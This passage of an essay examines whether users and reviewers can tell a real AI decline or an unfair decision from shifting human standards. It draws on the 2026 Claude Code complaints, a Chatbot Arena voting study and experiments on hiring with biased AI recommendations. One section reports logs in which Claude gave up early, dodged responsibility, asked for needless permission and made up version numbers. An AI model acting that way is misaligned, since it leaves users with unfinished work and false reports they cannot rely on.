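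In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. One engineer complained that people were making users question the quality of their own work. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had doubted themselves in a similar way.

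Users had less evidence for their explanations of the decline. Many suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save computing power. VentureBeat called those claims unproven, and Anthropic denies that it lowers quality to cope with demand. A user can see that the work has got worse but usually can't tell which of the many settings, servers and instructions is responsible.

### Why these cases don't show how often users are right

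All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company can only explain a fault it has found. The accounts show that users are sometimes right, but not how often, because they cover only confirmed faults and don't count false alarms.

Unconfirmed complaints don't show how often users are right either. In 2024, according to The Decoder, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declined, and Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread issues and hadn't changed the model. Users made similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI denied making significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. These may have been false alarms, but a company can also fail to find a fault that exists.

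When users complained that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had got worse, the Codex team investigated. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, only smaller issues and shifts in the tool's behaviour. A user called johnzfitch says in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he later traced a fault that had been in the released software since 1 October 2025, a month before that investigation ended. OpenAI fixed it in January 2026. It isn't clear how many of the earlier complaints this fault could explain.

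A week before Anthropic confirmed the Claude Code problems, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned a different theory, that perhaps users had got used to something that once felt magical and now noticed its flaws. The theory can't fully explain that case, because Claude Code did have faults that spring, but a lot of evidence supports it as a general account of how people judge AI.

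### Harsher verdicts on models that never changed

To find out whether people's standards change, researchers need people to judge an unchanged system over a long period without knowing which system it is. The public website Chatbot Arena provides such judgements. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

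They used only votes on pairs of models that were supposed to stay the same. These were dated releases, which developers publish as fixed versions, and models whose weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) are public and fixed. The model behind a product name can change. Earlier research they cite found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March. They therefore left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model, and kept 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

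Better models kept joining the site, so the monthly total of "both are bad" votes would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing each pair only with itself. In its simplest form, their model is

chance of a "both are bad" vote = αₚ + β × months since May 2023,

where αₚ is a separate starting level for each pair, p. Two weak models have a high αₚ and two strong ones a low αₚ. That leaves β to measure how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month.

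If voters' standards had not changed, β should have been about zero. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

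When a voter chooses "both are bad", she makes an absolute judgement by comparing each answer with a standard she has in mind, whereas voting for one answer is a relative judgement, because she compares the two with each other. Suppose she would give one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 7. If she accepts anything above 5, she votes for the better one. If her standard has risen to 8, she rejects both, although she would still pick the same answer if she had to choose.

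The votes from 2024 fit this description. That year supplied 92% of the votes on fixed pairs, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes for a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Over the seven months or so, the data are consistent with a change of at most about two points in that share in either direction, while "both are bad" rose by about 14. If voters had grown careless, their choices should have moved closer to an even split. The 2023 votes fit less well, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points in the early months, when few people voted.

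### Could something else explain the rise?

The models were supposed to stay the same throughout, but people's questions, the website and the voters could all have changed. Companies could also have changed the settings of a "fixed" model. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility, and the table gives the rise that remained.

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Adjust for language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
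| | Use only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the models differently | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Compare votes only between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different people voted | Follow the same voter over time | 1.90 |
| | Follow the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise is smaller in some of these tests but appears in all of them. Across 28 versions of the analysis, it ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one.

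The most telling result is that the same voters became harsher over time. Ratings of an unchanged product often fall, and researchers usually attribute this to later customers being harder to please than the early enthusiasts, but that doesn't explain why the same people changed. Newcomers were harsher too. On the same pair of models, the chance that a person's first vote would be "both are bad" was 1.25 percentage points higher for each month later that they first voted. They must have brought that standard with them, perhaps from using other AI systems. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so the change seems to build up slowly.

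The data rule out harder questions less firmly than any other explanation. The records contain labels for each prompt, such as whether it involves problem-solving, but no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts. People may have learned to ask questions that are difficult in ways the labels don't capture. Chen and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole rise. That number depends heavily on how much of the variation in votes one assumes prompts could explain, and it falls to 2.7 under the most generous assumption in their table.

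Voters may become harder to please because they want more from an answer before they accept it, or because they look more closely and notice flaws they used to miss. In the second case, their later verdicts would be more accurate. The votes don't show which has happened, but in either case someone who concluded that the model had got worse would be mistaken.

### Correcting for a standard that moves

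Chen and colleagues also tested correcting for this with frozen references. A frozen reference is an unchanged system or output that people judge again later, to show whether the judges have changed. On Arena, every fixed model can serve as a reference for the others.

The researchers looked at the 18 fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. In comparisons that included each model, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of the models. A company that tracked each model's ratings separately would have reported that those 17 had declined.

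For each model, they then measured the monthly change on pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that from the change on pairs that did. If rejections rise by ten points on pairs with the model and by nine on pairs without it, only one point might be due to the model. This correction cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. Chance alone would produce about one such change among the 18 models, so the correction isn't perfect, but it reduces the apparent declines from 17 to three. An organisation that saves a few old outputs and mixes them into its routine checks could make the same kind of correction.

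The study is a preprint, and its data end in August 2024, several generations of models ago, so nobody knows whether standards are still rising at that rate. The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people in an office, and one person may count as two voters. Arena's voters are also people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots. The researchers didn't know what other AI systems each voter had used. The models on the site also improved so steadily that the researchers can't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of anything else that grew over those months.

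The study also didn't test complaints directly. Arena's voters didn't know that they were judging old models, and nobody asked them whether a model had declined. A programmer who uses one tool every day has at least a vague memory of what it could do last month. That memory might keep her standard steady, or she might remember only the successes. The study identifies a plausible and strong cause of false complaints, but doesn't measure how many complaints result from it.

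### How to tell a real decline from a higher standard

How quickly the trouble started can help show whether the tool got worse or the user's standards rose. At Arena's average rate, someone who rejected 17% of a tool's answers on 4 March 2026 would have rejected about 20% seven weeks later, when Anthropic published its explanation. If a user says a tool handled a task on Monday but keeps failing at it on Thursday, rising standards are probably not the cause.

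A sudden start to complaints doesn't prove that a system has got worse. Rejections of unchanged pairs on Arena jumped by 5.0 points around the time GPT-4o arrived there in May 2024. They jumped by 8.7 points in August 2024, when another new model arrived and traffic to the site surged. A rival's launch or a wave of new users might therefore be mistaken for a fault.

Specific symptoms are better evidence because their meaning doesn't shift with expectations. Chinese characters in an English answer are wrong by anybody's standard. Anthropic fixed that fault after eight days, but took 30 and 34 days to fix the two problems that made Claude seem generally worse. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the company was already investigating when some of them began. Still, Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to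 find and fix the 2026 problems.

Logs let other people check a user's impression that a system has got worse. The most detailed complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reports that on 2 April she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command). She argued that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February and that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

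Some of her measures described what the tool did. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) says that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing more directly, with less context. Another measure counted how often an automatic check caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for permission it didn't need. According to TechRadar, that number rose from zero in early March to around ten a day afterwards.

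Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny and disputed that the logs showed a drop in reasoning. He said a display change now hid the model's reasoning from users, and the files saved on their computers didn't contain it. Anyone who analysed those files would therefore find less reasoning even if the model reasoned as much as ever. He also acknowledged that the model had set its own reasoning length since 9 February, and that the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

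Cherny's objection is strong against any measure that relies on the visible reasoning, but hiding the reasoning wouldn't change how many files the model opened before an edit, or how often it stopped early. However, the team's tasks may have changed over the same months, and Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, either of which could have affected those measures. dev.ua points out that Claude had written the report. Laurenzo said that the same prompt consistently produced the same result, which makes a random error less likely but wouldn't expose a mistake in the method.

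Three weeks after her post, Anthropic gave an explanation that supported part of her case. The jump in early March fits the lower effort setting, although the company didn't confirm that connection. None of the three causes it gave dates from February, so her claim about that month remains unconfirmed. Cherny's reply had left out the programming error that had been deleting Claude's reasoning since 26 March.

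A company can check things in its own logs that users can't check in theirs. In another exchange, Cherny, posting as bcherny, read five transcripts that a user had submitted. The records showed that effort had been set to high for every request, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, one of the February changes. Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user are slim evidence, but they gave the engineers a specific cause to investigate.

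The best evidence of whether a system has got worse comes from running the old and new versions on the same tasks. VentureBeat describes a widely shared claim that compared scores from different sets of tasks. The group behind a test called BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%.

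A developer who replied to Cherny's post had come closer to a proper comparison. After the quality of his results "nosedived", he found the new effort setting, raised it to the maximum, and had no terrible sessions afterwards. But he knew which setting he was using, so his expectations may have affected his judgement.

A blind comparison removes that problem, and it relies on relative judgement, which held steady on Arena in 2024. A user sees answers from the old and new versions to the same prompt, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. Any rise in her standards applies to both answers. If the versions are equally good, she should pick the old one about half the time. By the same sample-size formula, about 37 comparisons are enough to show a real preference if she picks the old one 70% of the time, and about 153 if she picks it 60% of the time.

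Getting the old version of a system may be harder than judging it. In the spring of 2026, a dated release of the model would not have helped, because the faults were in Claude Code, and programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A fair comparison also requires the old software, settings and instructions. If those are gone, users can still compare new answers with old ones to the same prompts, if they saved some before they began to suspect a problem.

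## Can a reviewer recognise unfairness one decision at a time?

Suppose the hiring manager watches the recording of every applicant the system rejected that week, including those in group B, and agrees with each rejection. The system could still be unfair to group B, and she would not be able to tell from the recordings.

Group fairness measures compare rates between groups, and a single decision can't show a rate. Someone who reviews one decision at a time can therefore find a gap only by remembering or recording each person's group and outcome, then comparing the rates across many decisions.

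In borderline cases, each decision can look fair even when the overall pattern does not. Say that 40 applicants, 20 from group A and 20 from group B, are so close to the line that accepting or rejecting any of them would be reasonable. If the system accepts 16 from group A and 4 from group B, a reviewer could defend each decision, even though hardly anyone would think it fair to accept group A applicants at four times the rate of group B.

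### What one decision can show

A reviewer can still find some kinds of unfairness in a single case, most clearly when a decision breaches a known standard. If the employer has promised to interview everyone who scores 70 or more, and the system rejects someone with 82, the reviewer doesn't need to look at anybody else. Jill Hughes made this kind of complaint about Workday's software, alleging that it wrongly identified her as lacking a minimum requirement.

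The reviewer can also object to the reason for a decision. If the system's explanation is that an applicant lost points for a career break, and the break was maternity leave, that is a bad reason no matter how the system treated everyone else. This check works only if the explanation gives the real reason.

The most direct evidence that group membership made a difference is a matched pair, such as two recordings that are identical except for the applicant's name but score 74 and 58. This evidence requires two decisions, though, and reviewers seldom see such pairs. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, give the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but doesn't know how he treats everyone else.

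An accusation of discrimination combines the claim that the treatment was unjust with the claim that group membership was the reason for it. The rejection of the applicant who scored 82 supports the first claim. The second usually takes more cases to support, because a software fault that affects every group equally could have caused that rejection.

### How many decisions reveal a gap

Suppose the system is wrong about 5% of group A and 10% of group B. With the same 5% and 80% figures as before, and equal numbers from both groups, the reviewer needs

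n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases from each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. This gives 343, the same number as for comparing two periods.

If only one applicant in ten belongs to group B, she has to go through about 3,430 cases to find 343 from that group. By then she has 3,087 cases from group A, many more than she needed. If she includes every group A case she sees in the comparison, she can stop at about 1,720 cases in total, which would still take her more than three years at ten a week.

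These figures assume that she scores every case perfectly. If she has only her flags, which would cover 13% of group A's cases and 16% of group B's, she needs many more cases.

| | Scored perfectly | Flagged by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in groups A and B | 5% and 10% | 13% and 16% |
| Cases needed from each group, in equal numbers | 343 | 1,703 |
| Total cases, if group B is a tenth of applicants | 3,430 | 17,030 |
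| Total cases, if she uses every case from group A | 1,720 | 9,240 |
| Time for that last total, at ten cases a week | 3.3 years | 17.8 years |

The manager must also require the same amount of evidence before flagging a decision about either group. If she flags decisions about group B more readily, her flags can show a gap that the system doesn't have, just as a shift in her criterion over time can look like a decline in the system.

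Large gaps are much easier to find. About a dozen scored cases from each group can distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 50%. Selection rates are also easier to compare, because nobody has to establish who was qualified. Detecting the gap between 45% and 31% in the earlier example takes about 148 applicants from each group, and an employer that records group membership may already have the figures.

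### Do people add the cases up in their heads?

Crosby, Clayton and colleagues (1986), in *Cognitive biases in the perception of discrimination*, showed people a company's pay data either case by case or in aggregate. Those who saw it case by case perceived less discrimination, although the underlying figures were the same.

Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, also compared the two formats. According to Opotow's (1992) summary in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, people could recognise the gap between women's and men's pay in either format, but only those who saw aggregate figures attributed it to sex discrimination. This is more encouraging about people's ability to notice a gap, but a reviewer who notices that women earn less and explains each case separately will probably not report a problem.

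Some patterns are hard to see even in summary figures. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), published in Psychological Science, showed people the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company. Participants easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less. They found it harder when the better-qualified sex earned more but not by enough, for example when women were much better qualified than men but earned only slightly more.

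The format can also affect which facts people take into account. In the experiments in *Beyond the incident* (Heineck and Deutsch, 2024), people perceived stronger discrimination when its victims had little control, but the difference was significant only when they saw the information in a table rather than in sequence.

Totals can mislead people too. Imagine an employer with two vacancies, one much harder to get than the other:

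| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easier job | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Harder job | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both jobs | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Group B does better in each job but much worse overall, because most of its members applied for the harder one. Someone who knows the jobs might think to look at each one separately. A table helps people find unfairness only if it sorts the cases sensibly.

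### When people see only the winners

Many people who judge a system's fairness see only the applicants it accepts or only those it rejects. The manager's colleague meets the accepted applicants, and she hardly ever meets one with a foreign accent. If only a tenth of all applicants have such an accent, about one in ten of the applicants she meets would have one if the system treated everyone alike.

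*A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on how people handle this situation. In the first, 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs and rejected the other half. Women made up 20% of the applicants, and the two sexes were equally qualified. Some participants read that 20% of the people hired were women, and others read that 20% of the people rejected were women. Each figure implies the other, and either one means that the principal hired half of the women and half of the men.

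Participants who saw the hiring figure judged, on average, that he had discriminated against women (5.64, where 5 was neutral), while those who saw the rejection figure judged that he had discriminated against men (4.53).

Hsee and Li explain this with two habits. People ignore the side they aren't shown, and they compare the side they see with an even split. Let a be the minority's share of the people accepted, r its share of the people rejected, and m its share of all applicants. Perceived discrimination against the minority is then

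(50% − a) + k for people who see the acceptances,
(r − 50%) + k for people who see the rejections,

where k stands for everything else that affects their judgement. When half of the applicants get in, a and r average out at m, so the two judgements differ by 100% − 2m. The difference disappears if the groups are equally large and grows as the minority gets smaller. A separate sample of 154 people supported the second habit. Asked for the ideal share of women among those hired or rejected, they gave averages of 49% and 47%, although only 20% of the applicants were women.

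Despite this effect, people can still recognise real discrimination. Another experiment described layoffs at a firm where 30% of the employees were southerners. In one version, southerners made up 10% of those who stayed and 50% of those who left. In the other, these figures were reversed.

| | Saw who stayed | Saw who left |
|---|---|---|
| Firm discriminated against southerners | 8.07 | 6.57 |
| Firm discriminated against northerners | 5.51 | 4.36 |

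Higher numbers mean people perceived more discrimination against southerners. People in both columns could tell the two firms apart, but showing them the other list changed their ratings more than half as much as reversing the discrimination did.

A company could therefore receive opposite complaints about the same fair system. Interviewers who meet accepted applicants might say it is biased against the minority, while staff who answer letters from rejected applicants might say it is biased against the majority.

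### A test with a known standard

Jakob and colleagues measured how well people distinguish fair decisions from unfair ones across many cases, which none of the experiments above did. They ran five online studies with about 1,700 participants, using what they call the Bias Detection Task.

Participants reviewed a company's decisions about pay rises. Each employee had three performance scores and deserved a rise if the average was above 3.5. Participants learned this standard by predicting decisions about anonymous employees and seeing the correct answer each time, until they had got 18 out of 20 right. They then read that there had been complaints of bias. They saw 256 new decisions, with a name and portrait beside the scores, and flagged any they suspected were biased. All 256 employees had average scores fairly close to 3.5.

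In the first study, the company's panel refused rises to half of the women who deserved them and gave rises to half of the men who didn't. All its other decisions were correct. Equal numbers of women and men deserved a rise, but the panel gave one to 25% of the women and 75% of the men.

| Study | What participants judged | People | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay decisions biased against women | 247 | 1.66 |
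| 2 | Pay decisions biased against women, or against men | 487 | 1.78 |
| 3 | Pay decisions with errors spread evenly between the sexes | 487 | 1.74 |
| 4 | Placements in two equally good departments | 240 | 2.18 |
| 5 | Their own pay decisions | 243 | 1.89 |

(Studies 4 and 5 also used one of the groups from Study 2 for comparison.)

The average participant in the first study had a d′ of 1.66 and a criterion of 0.15, which means they caught about 75% of the unjust decisions and flagged 16% of the just ones. That d′ is respectable, and close to the 1.81 assumed for the hiring manager. But a quarter of the decisions in that study were unjust. If only 5% had been unjust, about one flag in five would have been correct.

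### What makes people readier to suspect bias

Harm had a strong effect on the criterion. Participants were more willing to flag a refusal than a rise, whether or not the decision was just. In the third study, their criterion was 0.41 lower for refusals, while their sensitivity was only 0.07 higher. So they flagged many more refusals but were barely better at identifying the unjust ones.

The fifth study suggests why. Its participants decided for themselves who should get a rise, without seeing any panel decisions, and tended to be generous when in doubt. A refusal can therefore look biased simply because the reviewer would have said yes. This could mislead a generous hiring manager. If the system rejects more of group B's applicants because fewer of them are qualified, she will see more rejections from group B that look biased, even if the system makes no more mistakes about that group.

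Stereotypes about who usually suffers discrimination had a smaller effect, and only on the criterion. Participants flagged refusals more readily when the employee was a woman and rises more readily when the employee was a man, even in the third study, where the panel's mistakes had nothing to do with gender. Jakob and colleagues found no sign that participants were more accurate in cases that fitted the stereotype.

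In the first three studies combined, women were slightly more inclined than men to flag decisions. Men had somewhat higher sensitivity in every study, including the one where participants judged no panel decisions. Jakob and colleagues suspect that this difference in sensitivity reflects which men and women signed up, so it is a poor reason to prefer reviewers of either sex. The results also don't support the assumption that members of the disadvantaged group will be better at spotting unfair decisions.

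### Did participants notice the pattern?

After the task, participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated how often the panel had made each kind of mistake, on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (always). The ratings show what they had learned about groups from reviewing one decision at a time.

When the panel was biased against women in the usual way, participants noticed the direction of the bias. They gave 3.54 for deserving women who got no pay rise and 2.20 for undeserving women who got one, although the second mistake had never happened.

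The placement study used the same pattern of mistakes, but the panel assigned employees to one of two equally good departments, and no stereotype suggested which sex would end up in which. The corresponding ratings were 2.95 and 2.94. Participants hardly noticed that women were often subject to one kind of mistake and never to the other. Yet people in this study were the best at catching individual errors, with a d′ of 2.18.

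By the same formula as before, someone who kept a tally would have needed to see about 12 women and 12 men to distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 75%. Participants saw 128 of each. They had less reason to look for a gender pattern because nobody had asked them to and the arrangement did neither sex any obvious harm. A reviewer who checks scores for accuracy also has less reason to look for one.

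Expectations affected the pay studies as well. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no gender bias, participants rated a panel biased against women at 3.01. They rated a panel with an equally strong bias against men at 1.62, less than half as far from the midpoint. When there was no gender bias, the average rating was 2.24, so participants reported a slight bias against women that didn't exist. Jakob and colleagues think that stereotypes direct people's attention to some patterns, which lets them learn from the cases. An AI system can disadvantage people who aren't covered by any stereotype, such as applicants who use a particular recording app.

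### Why most reviewers have a harder job

The task was close to a best case for recognising unfair decisions. Participants had learned an exact standard, the screen showed all the information they needed to apply it, and they knew that employees had complained. The task was harder than ordinary work only because it included close calls.

The standard also tested for accuracy rather than fairness. A participant could have got a perfect score by flagging every decision that broke the rule while ignoring the names and portraits. In the third study, the panel's mistakes affected women and men equally, but catching one still counted as a hit. The d′ values therefore measure how well people spot undeserved outcomes, which is only the first of the two claims in an accusation of discrimination.

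A hiring manager seldom has a rule like "an average above 3.5". Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that standards of fair treatment are often unavailable. Without one, two careful reviewers can disagree about a decision even if neither has overlooked anything. *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (2022) points out that people can define discrimination so narrowly that only overt acts of hate qualify. Under that definition, an interview score could hardly ever count as discriminatory.

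People also disagree about whether a gap between groups is unfair once they know about it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible systems for both races:

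| | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each at its own level | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants knew nothing about them, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference, clearly above the one that gave both races the average accuracy.

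They also tended to prefer it to the system with 88% for everyone, although the evidence for this is weaker. This preference is strange, since 88% for everyone would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that such a system was possible.

Participants' ratings also depended on the amount of training data for each race. If the race with less data had the more accurate model, participants tended to see the difference as justified, presumably because one group's cancers were easier to detect. If the race with more data had the more accurate model, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. So a reviewer who knows how the developer collected the data may object to a gap that another reviewer accepts.

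Tong and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for differences in base rates because they worried that base rates would confuse people, so the study doesn't show how people respond to base rates themselves. Its participants were also unusually consistent, because it excluded 109 of the 194 people who finished the survey for failing checks on speed, for giving nearly identical ratings throughout, or for answering repeated questions differently. If many failed the repeated-question check, people's standards of fairness may shift even within one sitting.

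### Can people see unfairness that no metric measures?

A defender of human review could reply that the sample sizes above apply only to rates that somebody chose in advance. People may recognise unfairness that none of those rates measures.

Tong and colleagues' results partly support this. Their participants cared about why a gap existed, which a measure such as equal accuracy doesn't capture. But the researchers told them the accuracy for each race and how much training data there was, so the study shows that people have standards the usual metrics leave out, not that they can tell from individual cases when a system violates those standards.

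The reply is stronger when a single decision can reveal the unfairness. If the manager finds that the system marked an applicant down because a wheelchair was visible in the recording, that one case is enough to show that something is wrong. An employer that monitored only selection rates by sex and ethnicity would not have found it.

The manager's discovery doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the system treats disabled applicants worse overall. To find out, someone has to find other recordings with a visible wheelchair and compare their scores with those of similar applicants. The discovery makes this comparison possible because the employer now knows what to look for.

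Some objections are too vague to check this way. If the manager says only that a score "feels unfair", nobody can search for similar cases or tell whether her flag was a hit or a false alarm. She might still be right, as the uneasy testers at OpenAI were. The employer could show the case to other reviewers without telling them her opinion, and ask each to name what is wrong with it. If they independently name the same problem, the employer can look for it in other cases and count how often it occurs.

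## Do people catch discriminatory recommendations in practice?

Many employers rely on human reviewers to recognise unfair AI recommendations and overrule them. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. A reviewer who accepts a discriminatory recommendation may have missed the bias or noticed it and gone along with it. In an experiment, we can tell which happened only if we know what the participants knew about the bias.

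### Professionals who knew about the bias

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre told participants about the bias in advance.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI used the same information except gender and nationality.

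That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking were each given 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. HR staff earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. 460 professionals decided without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one.

The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them a list of its preferences, in which being male had high importance and being German had low importance. Plus and minus signs beside each applicant's gender and nationality showed how the AI had graded those traits. The experiment therefore tests whether people will override a system they know to be discriminatory more than whether they can detect discrimination.

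The HR professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This cost them money. Those with the generic AI chose applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average, but following its recommendations would have raised the average to 64.8. Following the fair AI's recommendations would have produced an average of 61.2, so a professional who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to prefer the generic AI, even though it discriminated.

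Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The researchers estimate that the professionals would choose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The professionals also favoured their compatriots. A German professional would choose an Italian over a similar German an estimated 44% of the time, while an Italian professional would do so about 51% of the time.

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. But German professionals were still less likely to choose Italians, even though this AI ignored nationality. With the generic AI, professionals from both countries chose fewer Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not disadvantaged their compatriots when they decided alone.

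The generic AI also clearly moved choices towards men, but it is less clear how far this led to discrimination against women overall. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), says that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The main analysis in their longer report says that discrimination against men decreased, and finds a bias against women among male professionals. Both publications show the size of these shifts only in charts.

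### Did the warning sink in?

Afterwards, the professionals rated how fair their AI had been on a four-point scale. HR staff rated the fair AI 0.14 points higher than the generic one, and bankers rated it 0.03 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some people may have forgotten the warning by then or not understood it. Others may have thought it was fair for an AI to use gender to make better predictions.

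Some evidence supports the second explanation. The professionals were asked whether it was acceptable in this survey to choose an applicant by gender, and their answers averaged slightly above "no, rarely". Their answers about nationality were similar. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. These 13 were volunteers, so they may not be typical.

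People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. An employer would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they resisted a biased system.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this conclusion, at least for reviewers who are paid for performance and lose nothing by discriminating. These professionals also ignored a great deal of good advice from the machine, so the results don't show that reviewers accept whatever it recommends.

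### When nobody mentions the bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who had received no warning. Most had little or no experience of hiring. The researchers told them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which disguised the purpose of the study and showed who wasn't paying attention. A careful participant therefore always picked two men from one racial group and one from the other.

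Participants made their first choice without AI, then three more with AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models, and reversed its direction for some participants. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants picked two white candidates and one other.

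| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

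Participants showed no clear racial preference of their own, but when the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted a little when its bias was severe.

Participants had hardly any chance to detect the bias, though, because each saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them deliberately balanced. A fair system that picked two of four equal candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. A single recommendation of two white men was therefore weak evidence of bias, and accepting it did not lower the quality of the shortlist. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings essay by the researchers, says that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such biases. The experiment is much better evidence that people fail to mitigate bias than that they cannot identify it, because nobody could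 have established a pattern from so few cases.

The equal qualifications may also explain why these people followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is an easy way to choose between them. The professionals compared applicants who differed in up to six ways, and most had their own ideas about which mattered. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

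Participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor were still influenced by them. When the AI recommended no white candidates for a high-status job, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

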